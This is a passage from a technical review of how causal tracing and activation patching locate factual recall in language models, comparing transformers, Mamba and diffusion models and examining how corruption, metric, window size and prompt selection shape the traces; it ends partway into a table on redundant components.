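To see what the subject's vector contains, they converted it into a ranking of possible words, as the model does with its final vector, and took the top 50. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, the share of matching words rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", none of which is in the prompt. The measure is loose. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list included "Indonesia" and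 "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token, the share of related words in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. They call the vector's gain of related words enrichment. It is better evidence of recall than the traces are, because the words about the subject go well beyond its name. Enrichment also begins lower in the network than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues emphasised. However, converting a vector into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

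Geva and colleagues' account of the last step differs more from the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues, who described attention as copying accumulated information to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues looked for layers where the attention output at the last token, converted into words, had the model's eventual answer as the top-ranked word. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the subject's own vector, however, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at that stage. Attention must therefore select one property from the many in the vector, and the relation, which has already reached the last token, presumably determines which.

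Some facts seem to be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head's weights linked a token of the subject directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". An MLP layer may supply "Apple" as one of many associations with the iPod, and an attention head may supply the same link again. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that facts are stored specifically in MLP layers, but it doesn't challenge the importance of the last subject token.

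### The same experiments on newer transformers

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated tracing and severing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The GPT and Llama models mostly matched the earlier pattern, with strong effects from early MLP layers at the last subject token. In the Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the same token also had a strong effect. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like the Llama models.

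Severing gave a different result for the Qwen models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, Choe and colleagues found that severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They attribute the conflict to the method, arguing that information can bypass a severed attention layer by other routes but cannot bypass a severed MLP layer, which works on each token separately. If they are right, the lack of change when Meng and colleagues severed attention is weaker evidence against attention than it appears. In GPT-2 XL itself, Choe and colleagues found that severing one attention layer removed 31% of the effect, compared with 70% for an MLP layer.

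Choe and colleagues then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, following Geva and colleagues. Removing early attention from the Qwen models sharply reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 predictions, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers. But early attention at the last subject token also combines the parts of a name. Without it, the model might fail to recognise the Space Needle, and related words would then disappear even if the MLP layers stored every fact. The results also don't show a clear difference between model families in where facts are stored. Llama 3.2 3B showed the usual MLP pattern under tracing, yet its share of related words dropped clearly when early attention was removed.

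*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that attention contributes at the early site in Qwen, but less than the MLP layers do. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching and found the same two sites in every language model it covered, with both MLP and attention layers involved at each. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accept images, the sites were the same when a picture rather than a name identified the subject. The location of the two sites has therefore held up better than the claim that only MLP layers are involved at the early one.

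### Tracing Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a language model of another type, a state-space model. It has neither attention nor separate MLP layers. As it processes a text, it carries a compact internal state forward from token to token and doesn't look back at each earlier token individually. Each layer consists of one block, which updates the vector for token $i$ as follows:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + W_o^{(l)}\left(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\right)$$

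Here $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, $g$ is a gate that the block computes from the current token alone, $\otimes$ multiplies them number by number, and $W_o$ is a weight matrix.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, the largest model of the family at the time. They corrupted prompts by swapping the subject instead of adding noise. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in the clean prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" changed the correct answer from basketball to soccer. They also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so a value of 1 means full recovery.

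Both sites also appeared in Mamba. The boundary between them was even sharper than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. Up to layer 46, restoring a vector had a strong effect only at the last subject token. After that layer, restoring the vector at the last prompt token recovered the whole loss.

The roles of the components inside each layer were less clear. The $s$ states, which carry information between tokens, had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found no state that, like a transformer's MLP layers, had a strong effect only at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak. When they cut the paths one at a time at the early site, each cut reduced the effect. Cutting the block's complete output reduced it most, as expected, because that cut also removes $s$ and $g$. Mamba therefore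 recalls facts at the same point in the sentence as a transformer does, but the experiments did not clearly identify which component is responsible.

To follow the flow of information, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced one token's contribution to $s$ with an average over many texts, so later tokens received nothing specific from that token. Blocking the relation words this way had the largest effect in the early-to-middle layers, lowering the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject mattered in the early layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of multi-token names, and again in layers 43 to 48, where it appears to pass on information about the subject.

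This looks like the sequence that Geva and colleagues found, but the intervention was cruder because it cut a token off from all later tokens, not only the last. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked single connections and tested 672 facts that all their main models answered correctly. In GPT-2 and both generations of Mamba, the last token needed the subject in the later part of the middle layers. GPT-2 relied on the relation in the very early layers, while the Mamba models relied on it mainly in the later ones. The early effect that Sen Sharma and colleagues observed may therefore have come from cutting relation words off from each other, rather than from blocking information on its way to the last token.

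Endy and colleagues also found a result they could not explain. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, however low it had been before. Removing information seems unlikely to supply a missing fact, so we cannot always infer where information was travelling from a change in the output after a knockout.

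Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site may result from processing text from left to right. A model can first identify a subject at the end of its name, and recalling the subject's properties there makes them available for the text that follows. Masked diffusion models offer a partial test because they fill in missing words using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced models of both kinds and found an early site at the last subject token in all of them, but in the diffusion models the peak was weaker and recall was spread more widely.

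*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on CounterFact prompts. Restoring MLP outputs only at the early peak recovered nearly as much as restoring them in all layers (0.917 against 0.967), and the strongest effects moved from the subject to the missing word only in the last few layers. Dream-7B also showed the pattern, but it may have inherited it from Qwen, the left-to-right model whose weights its developers started from. Left-to-right processing may sharpen the early site, but these results suggest it isn't required.

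## How the corruption, the metric and the choice of prompts change the trace

A causal trace depends on the model and on four decisions by the experimenter: how to corrupt the subject, how to score the output, how many layers to restore at once, and which prompts to average over. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise, measured the probability of the true object, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and averaged over prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Later experiments varied each of these choices and showed that all four affect the peak in the middle MLP layers, which is a main piece of evidence for the localised-fact hypothesis.

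### Noise or another subject

Gaussian noising works on any single prompt, but a swap must keep the token count the same, which rules out many otherwise sensible choices. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, limits its patching experiments to replaced or misspelled words.

The noise has to be strong enough to substantially lower the probability of the correct answer. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. At one standard deviation, the average total effect was very small, so restoring any state could recover little probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that with noise only slightly weaker than the original setting, the model can still find the correct completion. An experimenter can catch this mistake by checking the total effect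 before looking at any map of indirect effects.

Zhang and Nanda compared the two corruptions on their 145 pairs. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with subject swaps, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with subject swaps. GPT-2 large also showed a more pronounced peak with noise.

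Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, giving its layers inputs unlike any they received in training. To look for signs of this, they tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads complete these sentences, so Zhang and Nanda could compare each head's behaviour with its normal role. Heads called name movers attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name. On clean prompts, an average of 58% of their attention went to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", "John" became the right answer and the name movers attended to it in much the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

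They then restored a second group of heads, which normally determines where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged more than the information it was supposed to remove. It also made a head that detects repeated names seem to worsen the answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps the model. On another task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, the two corruptions identified mostly different heads, and those found with swaps agreed better with earlier studies.

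Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and none of it comes from factual recall. They think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, the effects of MLP layers were up to four times more concentrated with swaps than with noise, and for multiplication the two methods nearly matched.

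Meng and colleagues had already tested several other corruptions in their original paper. Corrupting the token after the subject as well weakened the effects somewhat but did not change the pattern. They also tried random values with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and uniform noise within three standard deviations. Both produced smaller total effects that were still large enough for tracing. These checks make it unlikely that the peak depends on one particular noise distribution. However, none of them replaces the subject with another real one, so the objection that noise itself disturbs the model remains.

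Subject swaps trace only what differs between the two subjects. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but misses any that respond to political leaders in general or make the answer a country. Noise removes this shared information too. Part of the higher peak under noise may therefore come from MLP layers that restore what the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum have in common, such as being famous buildings. Those layers would contribute to the answer without favouring Paris over Rome. A swap also leaves a rival answer in the corrupted run, because the layers that the experimenter doesn't restore may continue to supply "Rome". Zhang and Nanda's experiments on facts don't separate these explanations for the higher peak from the off-distribution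 one.

A swap changes the wording of a prompt as well as the fact. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on testing how models behave when a prompt changes, points out that the measured effect of changing a variable such as a patient's gender therefore includes the effect of the new wording. For example, swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum also removes the ordinary word "Tower". Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of such incidental differences.

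Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a third corruption, which replaces the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. It can delete information the model needs, or it can "spoof" the model by inserting information that makes it treat the input as a different one or that conflicts with the rest of the prompt. The constant carries no information about the particular subject, and it is trained to do as little harm as possible, which is meant to limit spoofing. Gaussian noise is added to the original embedding, so some information about the subject can survive.

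Li and Janson compared noise with a trained constant on a test set of facts for GPT-2 XL. Noise reduced the average probability of the true object from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%. The constant also gave more concentrated traces. With the constant, restoring attention outputs in layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, where attention at the last token seems to matter little, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. At the subject's tokens, restoring windows of nine attention layers had strong effects in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with the constant, but slightly positive effects across most of the network with noise. These results call for some caution because the constant was trained to maximise recovery once a component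 is restored, which favours high peaks, although Li and Janson measured the results on facts held out of training.

Researchers now usually recommend swaps for comparisons like the one between Paris and Rome. Zhang and Nanda advise using swaps whenever the tokens can be matched and noise otherwise, and Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had recently made little use of noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which all evaluation used counterfactual inputs. The choice between swaps and noise matters more for the role of MLP layers in the early site than for the site as a whole. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found the early site using swaps in Mamba.

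### Scoring the restored run

The main alternative to probability is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the true object minus its score for the false one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this equals the log-odds between the two answers. A difference of 0 means the two are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favor of the true object by about 2.7.

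Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference so that prompts with large and small gaps are comparable:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives a logit difference of 6 between "Paris" and "Rome", and the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum gives −6. After the experimenter restores one state, the difference is 0. The normalised effect is (0 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.5, so the restoration has closed half the gap.

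The same steps look different when measured in probability. If we assume for simplicity that all the probability goes to these two cities, "Paris" has a probability of about 0.2% at a logit difference of −6, 4.7% at −3 and 50% at 0. A component that moves the difference from −6 to −3 adds less than 5 percentage points, and one that moves it from −3 to 0 adds about 45, although each closes a quarter of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference the more natural unit because the logits depend almost linearly on the running sum of the layers' outputs. In their example, the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sudden jump in probability.

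The metric also affects which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of GPT-2 XL's prompts and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

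With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect across layers than the last subject token. Part of the last subject token's apparent dominance therefore comes from measuring in probability. The result doesn't rule out the early site, since a sum over all layers can hide a peak in a few of them.

More seriously, probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. It can't fall below zero, so when the corruption has already brought it close to zero, a harmful component can barely lower it further. If restoring a component lowers the logit difference in the example from −6 to −8, the normalised effect is about −0.17, which is easy to notice. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.25% to 0.03%, and a drop of 0.2 percentage points is hard to distinguish from the other small effects.

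This happened with two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. After a swap, that name had an average probability of 3%, so no restoration could score below −3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. That put the threshold at −2.7, and one of the two heads, at −2.2, went undetected. Noise left the name with a probability of 13%, and both heads were detected. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05%. Probability then detected neither head, though logit difference still could.

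The logit difference can mislead in the opposite direction. In a corrupted run about the Colosseum, "Rome" is far more probable than "Paris". A patch that breaks the model and spreads its predictions evenly over the vocabulary will lower "Rome" more than "Paris", and so push the difference towards 0. The score of 0.5 in the example above could therefore mean either that the restored state supplied half of what was needed for "Paris" or that both cities became equally unlikely. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately, which would tell these cases apart.

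KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, avoids the choice of a false object. Zhang and Nanda compute the patching effect as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

where each $P$ is the model's complete distribution over the next token. The effect is positive if the restoration brings the distribution closer to that of the clean run. This suits a search for everything that changes the output, including harmful components. For a question about Paris and Rome it is less specific, because a change in the probability of "the" also counts.

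Other scores can create peaks almost by themselves. The rank of the correct answer can stay the same through many useful contributions, then jump when one of them moves the answer past a competitor, so a single layer may look decisive. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a metric that Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic. One of its terms divides the gain in probability by the probability in the corrupted run, which is usually tiny after a swap. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the differences between layers and produces a very sharp peak.

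In some experiments the metric hardly matters. *Weight Patching* (2026) traced a task about capitals in Llama-3.1-8B and got nearly identical maps from KL divergence and from a measure of similarity between internal vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

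### Restoring one layer or ten

Moving a ten-layer window through the network reveals effects that were negligible for single MLP layers, but the height and width of the resulting peak depend partly on the window.

Restoring ten layers at a time can make the band of important layers look wider than it is. A point plotted at layer 17 shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22. If only layer 17 mattered, all ten windows containing it would show an effect, at ten different points on the map. A peak at layer 17 is therefore evidence about a range of layers, but is only weak evidence about layer 17 itself.

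To examine the height of the peak, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP layers one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently and the metric were linear, this sum would match the effect of restoring all five together. With the original settings, which used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer traces had only a weak peak around layer 15, and no combination of corruption and metric gave a strong one.

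Part of this gap could arise because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference. Suppose five layers each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −6, again with only two possible answers. Restoring any one of them raises the probability of the true object by about 0.4 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to roughly 2 points. Restoring all five brings the difference to −1 and raises the probability by about 27 points. This joint effect is more than ten times the sum, even though each layer adds to the logit difference independently.

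That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found at least a 20% higher peak with joint restoration across their combinations of metrics, corruptions and window sizes. They suggest two other explanations. When an experimenter restores only layer 15, the layers on either side still add corrupted outputs to the same vector, and restoring the whole window stops this. Several layers may also jointly carry out a step that none of them can complete alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second possibility with a component C that works only if both A and B are intact. In a corrupted run, restoring only A or only B has no effect because the other is still damaged, but restoring both repairs C. An experimenter who restored one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters.

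A tall peak under a wide window can therefore come from a real joint computation or from many small contributions that the method has amplified. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, using windows only if the individual effects are small, and treating the result as the effect of the whole window. A different corruption can sometimes make windows unnecessary. With their learned constant, Li and Janson found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability at the last token, much more than the other attention layers did. A window covering layers 30 to 34 would have hidden the difference between these three layers and layers 31 and 33.

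### Which prompts go into the average

A trace describes only the prompts used to produce it, even when the corruption, metric and window are well chosen. What it measures depends on which part of the prompt varies. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to trace how the model handles the landmark, and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to trace how it selects the attribute. In the sentences about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda's traces missed most of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with nearly every combination of corruption and metric when they corrupted the first mention of each name.

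A correct answer need not come from a stored fact. GPT-2 XL may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a method for making test sets that separate such cases. It includes separate sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because each model has learned different facts and shortcuts.

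PRISM uses three criteria. The first is whether the prediction completes a fact at all, which excludes words such as "the". The second is confidence. Saynova and colleagues count an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The third is whether the model could have reached the answer by a shortcut, and they use three filters to detect this:

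- The lexical filter looks for the answer inside the subject's name.
- The name filter gives the model a prompt such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and flags the fact if the original answer is among the top ten predictions.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and flags the fact if the answer is still among the top ten.

They also use Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether a model is likely to have memorised a fact, with a threshold score of 1,000. The criteria give four groups, shown here with examples from the GPT-2 XL set and the places where restoring MLP outputs had the strongest effect.

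| Group | Example and prediction | Selection | Main effect in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Well-known real subject; confident and correct answer; no shortcut detected | Middle layers, last subject token |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan | Invented subject; confident answer; one type of shortcut detected | No clearly decisive position |
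| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (correct: Berlin) | Obscure real subject; answer appears for only one wording | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Generic text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the | Shortened Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a name or number | Late layers, last token of the prompt |

Saynova and colleagues first applied the filters to 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, the same set used for earlier tracing results. They flagged 510 that the model probably answered using heuristics. Of these, 335 had only a prompt shortcut, 155 only a name shortcut, and 20 both. Another check found 365 prompts about subjects with a popularity score below 1,000, including 172 of the 510. About 478 prompts, or 40%, remained as likely cases of exact recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because the confidence test needs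 several wordings of each fact and CounterFact gave them only one.

The total effect also revealed some unsuitable prompts. For 22 of the 1,209, adding noise to the subject made the model's answer more probable, and 18 of these had a prompt shortcut. A prompt that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice" can be completed with "hockey" whoever the player is, so adding noise to the name removes little of the information the model needs. Eight prompts contained the word "not", as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", for which the dataset counts "medicine" as the correct completion. These mistakes arose because the model had generated part of each prompt.

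Saynova and colleagues then traced 1,000 prompts from each PRISM group, using the noise settings of the original study. Only the exact recall prompts produced the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for the early site in exact recall. Generic text showed no peak, which is consistent with the idea that these layers help to retrieve facts.

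Saynova and colleagues next combined 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average again looked like the original result, although 67% of the prompts came from groups that don't show the peak on their own. This shows that an average can have a clear peak that most of its prompts lack. They say it doesn't prove that the earlier averages were mixtures of this kind.

One reason is that confident predictions have more probability to lose and regain. Suppose noise lowers one answer from 80% to 10% and another from 6% to 2%. Restoring a state that recovers half of each loss adds 35 points to the first and 2 to the second, so the first dominates the average. Saynova and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each indirect effect by the size of the total effect for the same prompt and limiting the result to between −1 and 1. This weakened the peak for the mixture but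 did not remove it. A large difference between the raw and normalized averages suggests that the prompts do not all behave alike.

The groups also differed when Saynova and colleagues blocked attention, following Geva and colleagues' method. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, about 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Blocking its attention to the relation words lowered the probability by 15% to 45% for exact recall and about 50% for guesswork. Geva and colleagues' figures of 60% for the subject and up to 45% for the relation may therefore average over different ways of reaching an answer. A small neural network could also identify a prompt's group from its pattern of indirect effects with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

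The filters can detect that a shortcut is available, but not whether the model used it, and they miss some shortcuts. In the GPT-2 XL data, Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 confident predictions that no filter flagged, even though the subjects were invented. For example, the model associated the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers left these cases out of the heuristic group, but similar shortcuts involving real subjects could have entered the exact-recall group. That group's 1,322 prompts are rewordings of only 191 facts. PRISM covers seven relations in English, and the experiments used only prompts that begin with the subject.

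The main difficulty is that the groups differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. Exact recall involves popular subjects and tends to produce more confident predictions, while the heuristic prompts are about people and places that don't exist. The main results used the prompts with the highest prediction probabilities in each group. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing with the least probable predictions, the last token of the prompt had larger effects. They suggest that their confidence test may be too crude, or that models work differently when an answer has a low probability. Some of the difference between recall and guesswork may therefore come from differences in prediction probability. All of these traces used Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether the peak for exact recall would also appear with a subject swap.

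## When the trace shows no single storage site

Filters such as PRISM's remove many prompts that a model answers by guessing or by a shortcut, but even a fact the model knows may not produce a peak in the middle layers at the last subject token. The peak may be at another token, move when the wording changes, or split into many small effects. In some model families, attention also plays a larger part than it does in GPT-2 XL. A flat or odd trace doesn't show which of these has happened, so each needs its own check.

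### When an earlier token decides

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues compare two similar prompts about Microsoft products. For NTFS, a file system, the MLP layers had their decisive effect at the last letter of the name, as in the average trace. For Windows Media Player, that effect came at "Windows", and the last words of the name mattered little. Some of the information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media". In a prompt about the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the answer did not depend on "Electric".

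A plausible explanation is that the word "Windows" is enough for the model to predict Microsoft. The trace probably shows a link between Windows and Microsoft that the model uses for many products, rather than a separate memory about Windows Media Player.

Two other traces in the appendix are less clearly cases of recall. GPT-2 XL seems to have inferred where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the title "Madame". This inference resembles the name shortcuts that PRISM filters out. In a prompt about a performer's instrument, no run of MLP outputs within the subject's name was decisive. The model apparently relied on the word "performing" to guess the piano, and Meng and colleagues call this a typical low-confidence trace.

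An experimenter has to map every token of the subject to recognise a deciding token that comes early. If the plot covered only the last subject token, the fact about Windows Media Player would seem to have no storage site. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, restoring states at the last subject token had a negative effect, while restoring them at an earlier token had a strong positive one. As a follow-up, the experimenter can keep "Windows" and replace "Media Player" with other words of the same token length. If the model still outputs "Microsoft", the first word is sufficient to produce the answer.

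Meng and colleagues chose these traces as illustrations, so the traces don't show how common the exceptions are. Another of their measurements suggests that the best location varies a good deal. For each prompt, they looked for the ten consecutive MLP outputs that best restored the answer. Restoring these outputs raised the average probability of the true object to 23.6%, close to the clean run's 27.0%, and recovered about 82% of the loss. The best fixed location recovered only 35%. Part of the difference is again due to picking the maximum for each prompt, and some of the best locations may lie outside the subject. Still, the figures are consistent with each fact having a fairly compact site whose location differs between facts.

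### When the peak moves with the wording

In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts. They used it to trace the same fact in GPT-2 XL under several wordings, keeping only prompts the model completed correctly.

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
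| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

These few examples do not establish a rate of disagreement. Benz and colleagues say that other facts behaved similarly and that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model, but that the variation needs closer study before anyone draws firm conclusions. They conclude that tracing may be unsuitable for choosing a single layer, and connect this with work on editing by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that the traced layer is largely unrelated to the layer where an edit works best.

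The peak can move to a different layer even if the model retrieves the fact in the same place. The first and third prompts in the table both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and the vectors at "Tower" can't depend on later words, so the clean vectors there are identical in both prompts. If both peaks are at the subject, the move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model uses those vectors later in the prompt or from the random noise.

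Noise alone can move a peak when several layers have similar effects. Suppose that restoring layers 12, 16 and 20 recovers 9.8, 10.0 and 9.9 percentage points. Layer 16 is the peak, but new samples of noise could easily move it to layer 20. Benz and colleagues give the winning layer for each prompt without the margin, so it is hard to tell whether their peaks are distinct or near-ties.

The prompt's wording can also hint at the answer. In the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely words at layers 3 and 2, well before the traced layers. Benz and colleagues suspect that early layers match "downtown" with "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" to the front of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, but the peak stayed at layer 14.

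It therefore makes sense to trace several wordings with several samples of noise, and to report every layer whose effect is close to the maximum. If the same band of layers appears each time, the fact has a stable region, even if the layer with the largest effect changes. The band may differ between facts. For "Elon Musk was born in", the tool's trace pointed to layer 7.

### When several parts each add a little

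Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models recall facts by adding up several independent contributions, none of which has to be enough on its own. They studied 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b.

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component's output directly raises or lowers a word's score. This is possible because the model's raw scores depend almost linearly on the running sum of those outputs. Chughtai and colleagues also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", this shows how much of a head's contribution comes from "The Colosseum" and how much comes from "is in the country of".

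They found four sources of the answer at the last token of the prompt:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- MLP layers raise many possible answers to the relation, without a preference for the correct one.

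A subject head had to contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and a relation head had to do the reverse.

The combined scores from two groups of heads can favor one answer even when neither group does so alone. For example, if the subject heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 3 to "Italy" and "Spain", each group leaves a tie. Together they give "Italy" 6 and the other two words 3 each, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable as either. Chughtai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model could detect multiples of 6 by adding 1 to "true" for multiples of 2, adding another 1 for multiples of 3, and always giving "false" a score of 1.5. "True" then outscores "false" only for multiples of both 2 and 3.

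The model's wrong answers fit this account. For the Colosseum prompt, it ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", a wrong country, and "Rome", a fact about the wrong relation. Subject heads also responded when their information was irrelevant. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised "basketball" considerably.

A subject swap between the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower would largely miss the relation heads, because they raise the logits of much the same countries in both runs. Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important relation heads and found no loss of performance on average. They took this as evidence that these heads do not depend on the subject, but it also means that a component can directly support the correct answer and have no effect in the trace. Direct logit attribution can reveal such a component, but it misses components that work only through later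 ones.

The additive account is mostly about how the model extracts an answer at the end of the prompt, so it is compatible with an early site at the subject. Subject heads read from the same enriched vector that Geva and colleagues described. The two accounts differ on the next step, in which Geva and colleagues say attention selects the right property, while Chughtai and colleagues say several heads bring in right and wrong properties together. Chughtai and colleagues draw their evidence from a small set of categorical facts, such as sports and countries. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models on two relations. However, they did not measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they describe the boundary of the mixed heads as somewhat fuzzy.

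### Redundancy and backup

Components that contribute separately are a fairly easy case for patching one at a time, because their individual effects on the logit difference roughly sum to their joint effect. Other arrangements are more misleading. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and two components, A and B, account for the whole change. An experimenter can restore their clean outputs in the corrupted run and measure the gain, or insert their corrupted outputs into the clean run and measure the loss.

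| Arrangement | Gain from restoring A / B / both | Loss from corrupting A / B / both |
|---|---|---|
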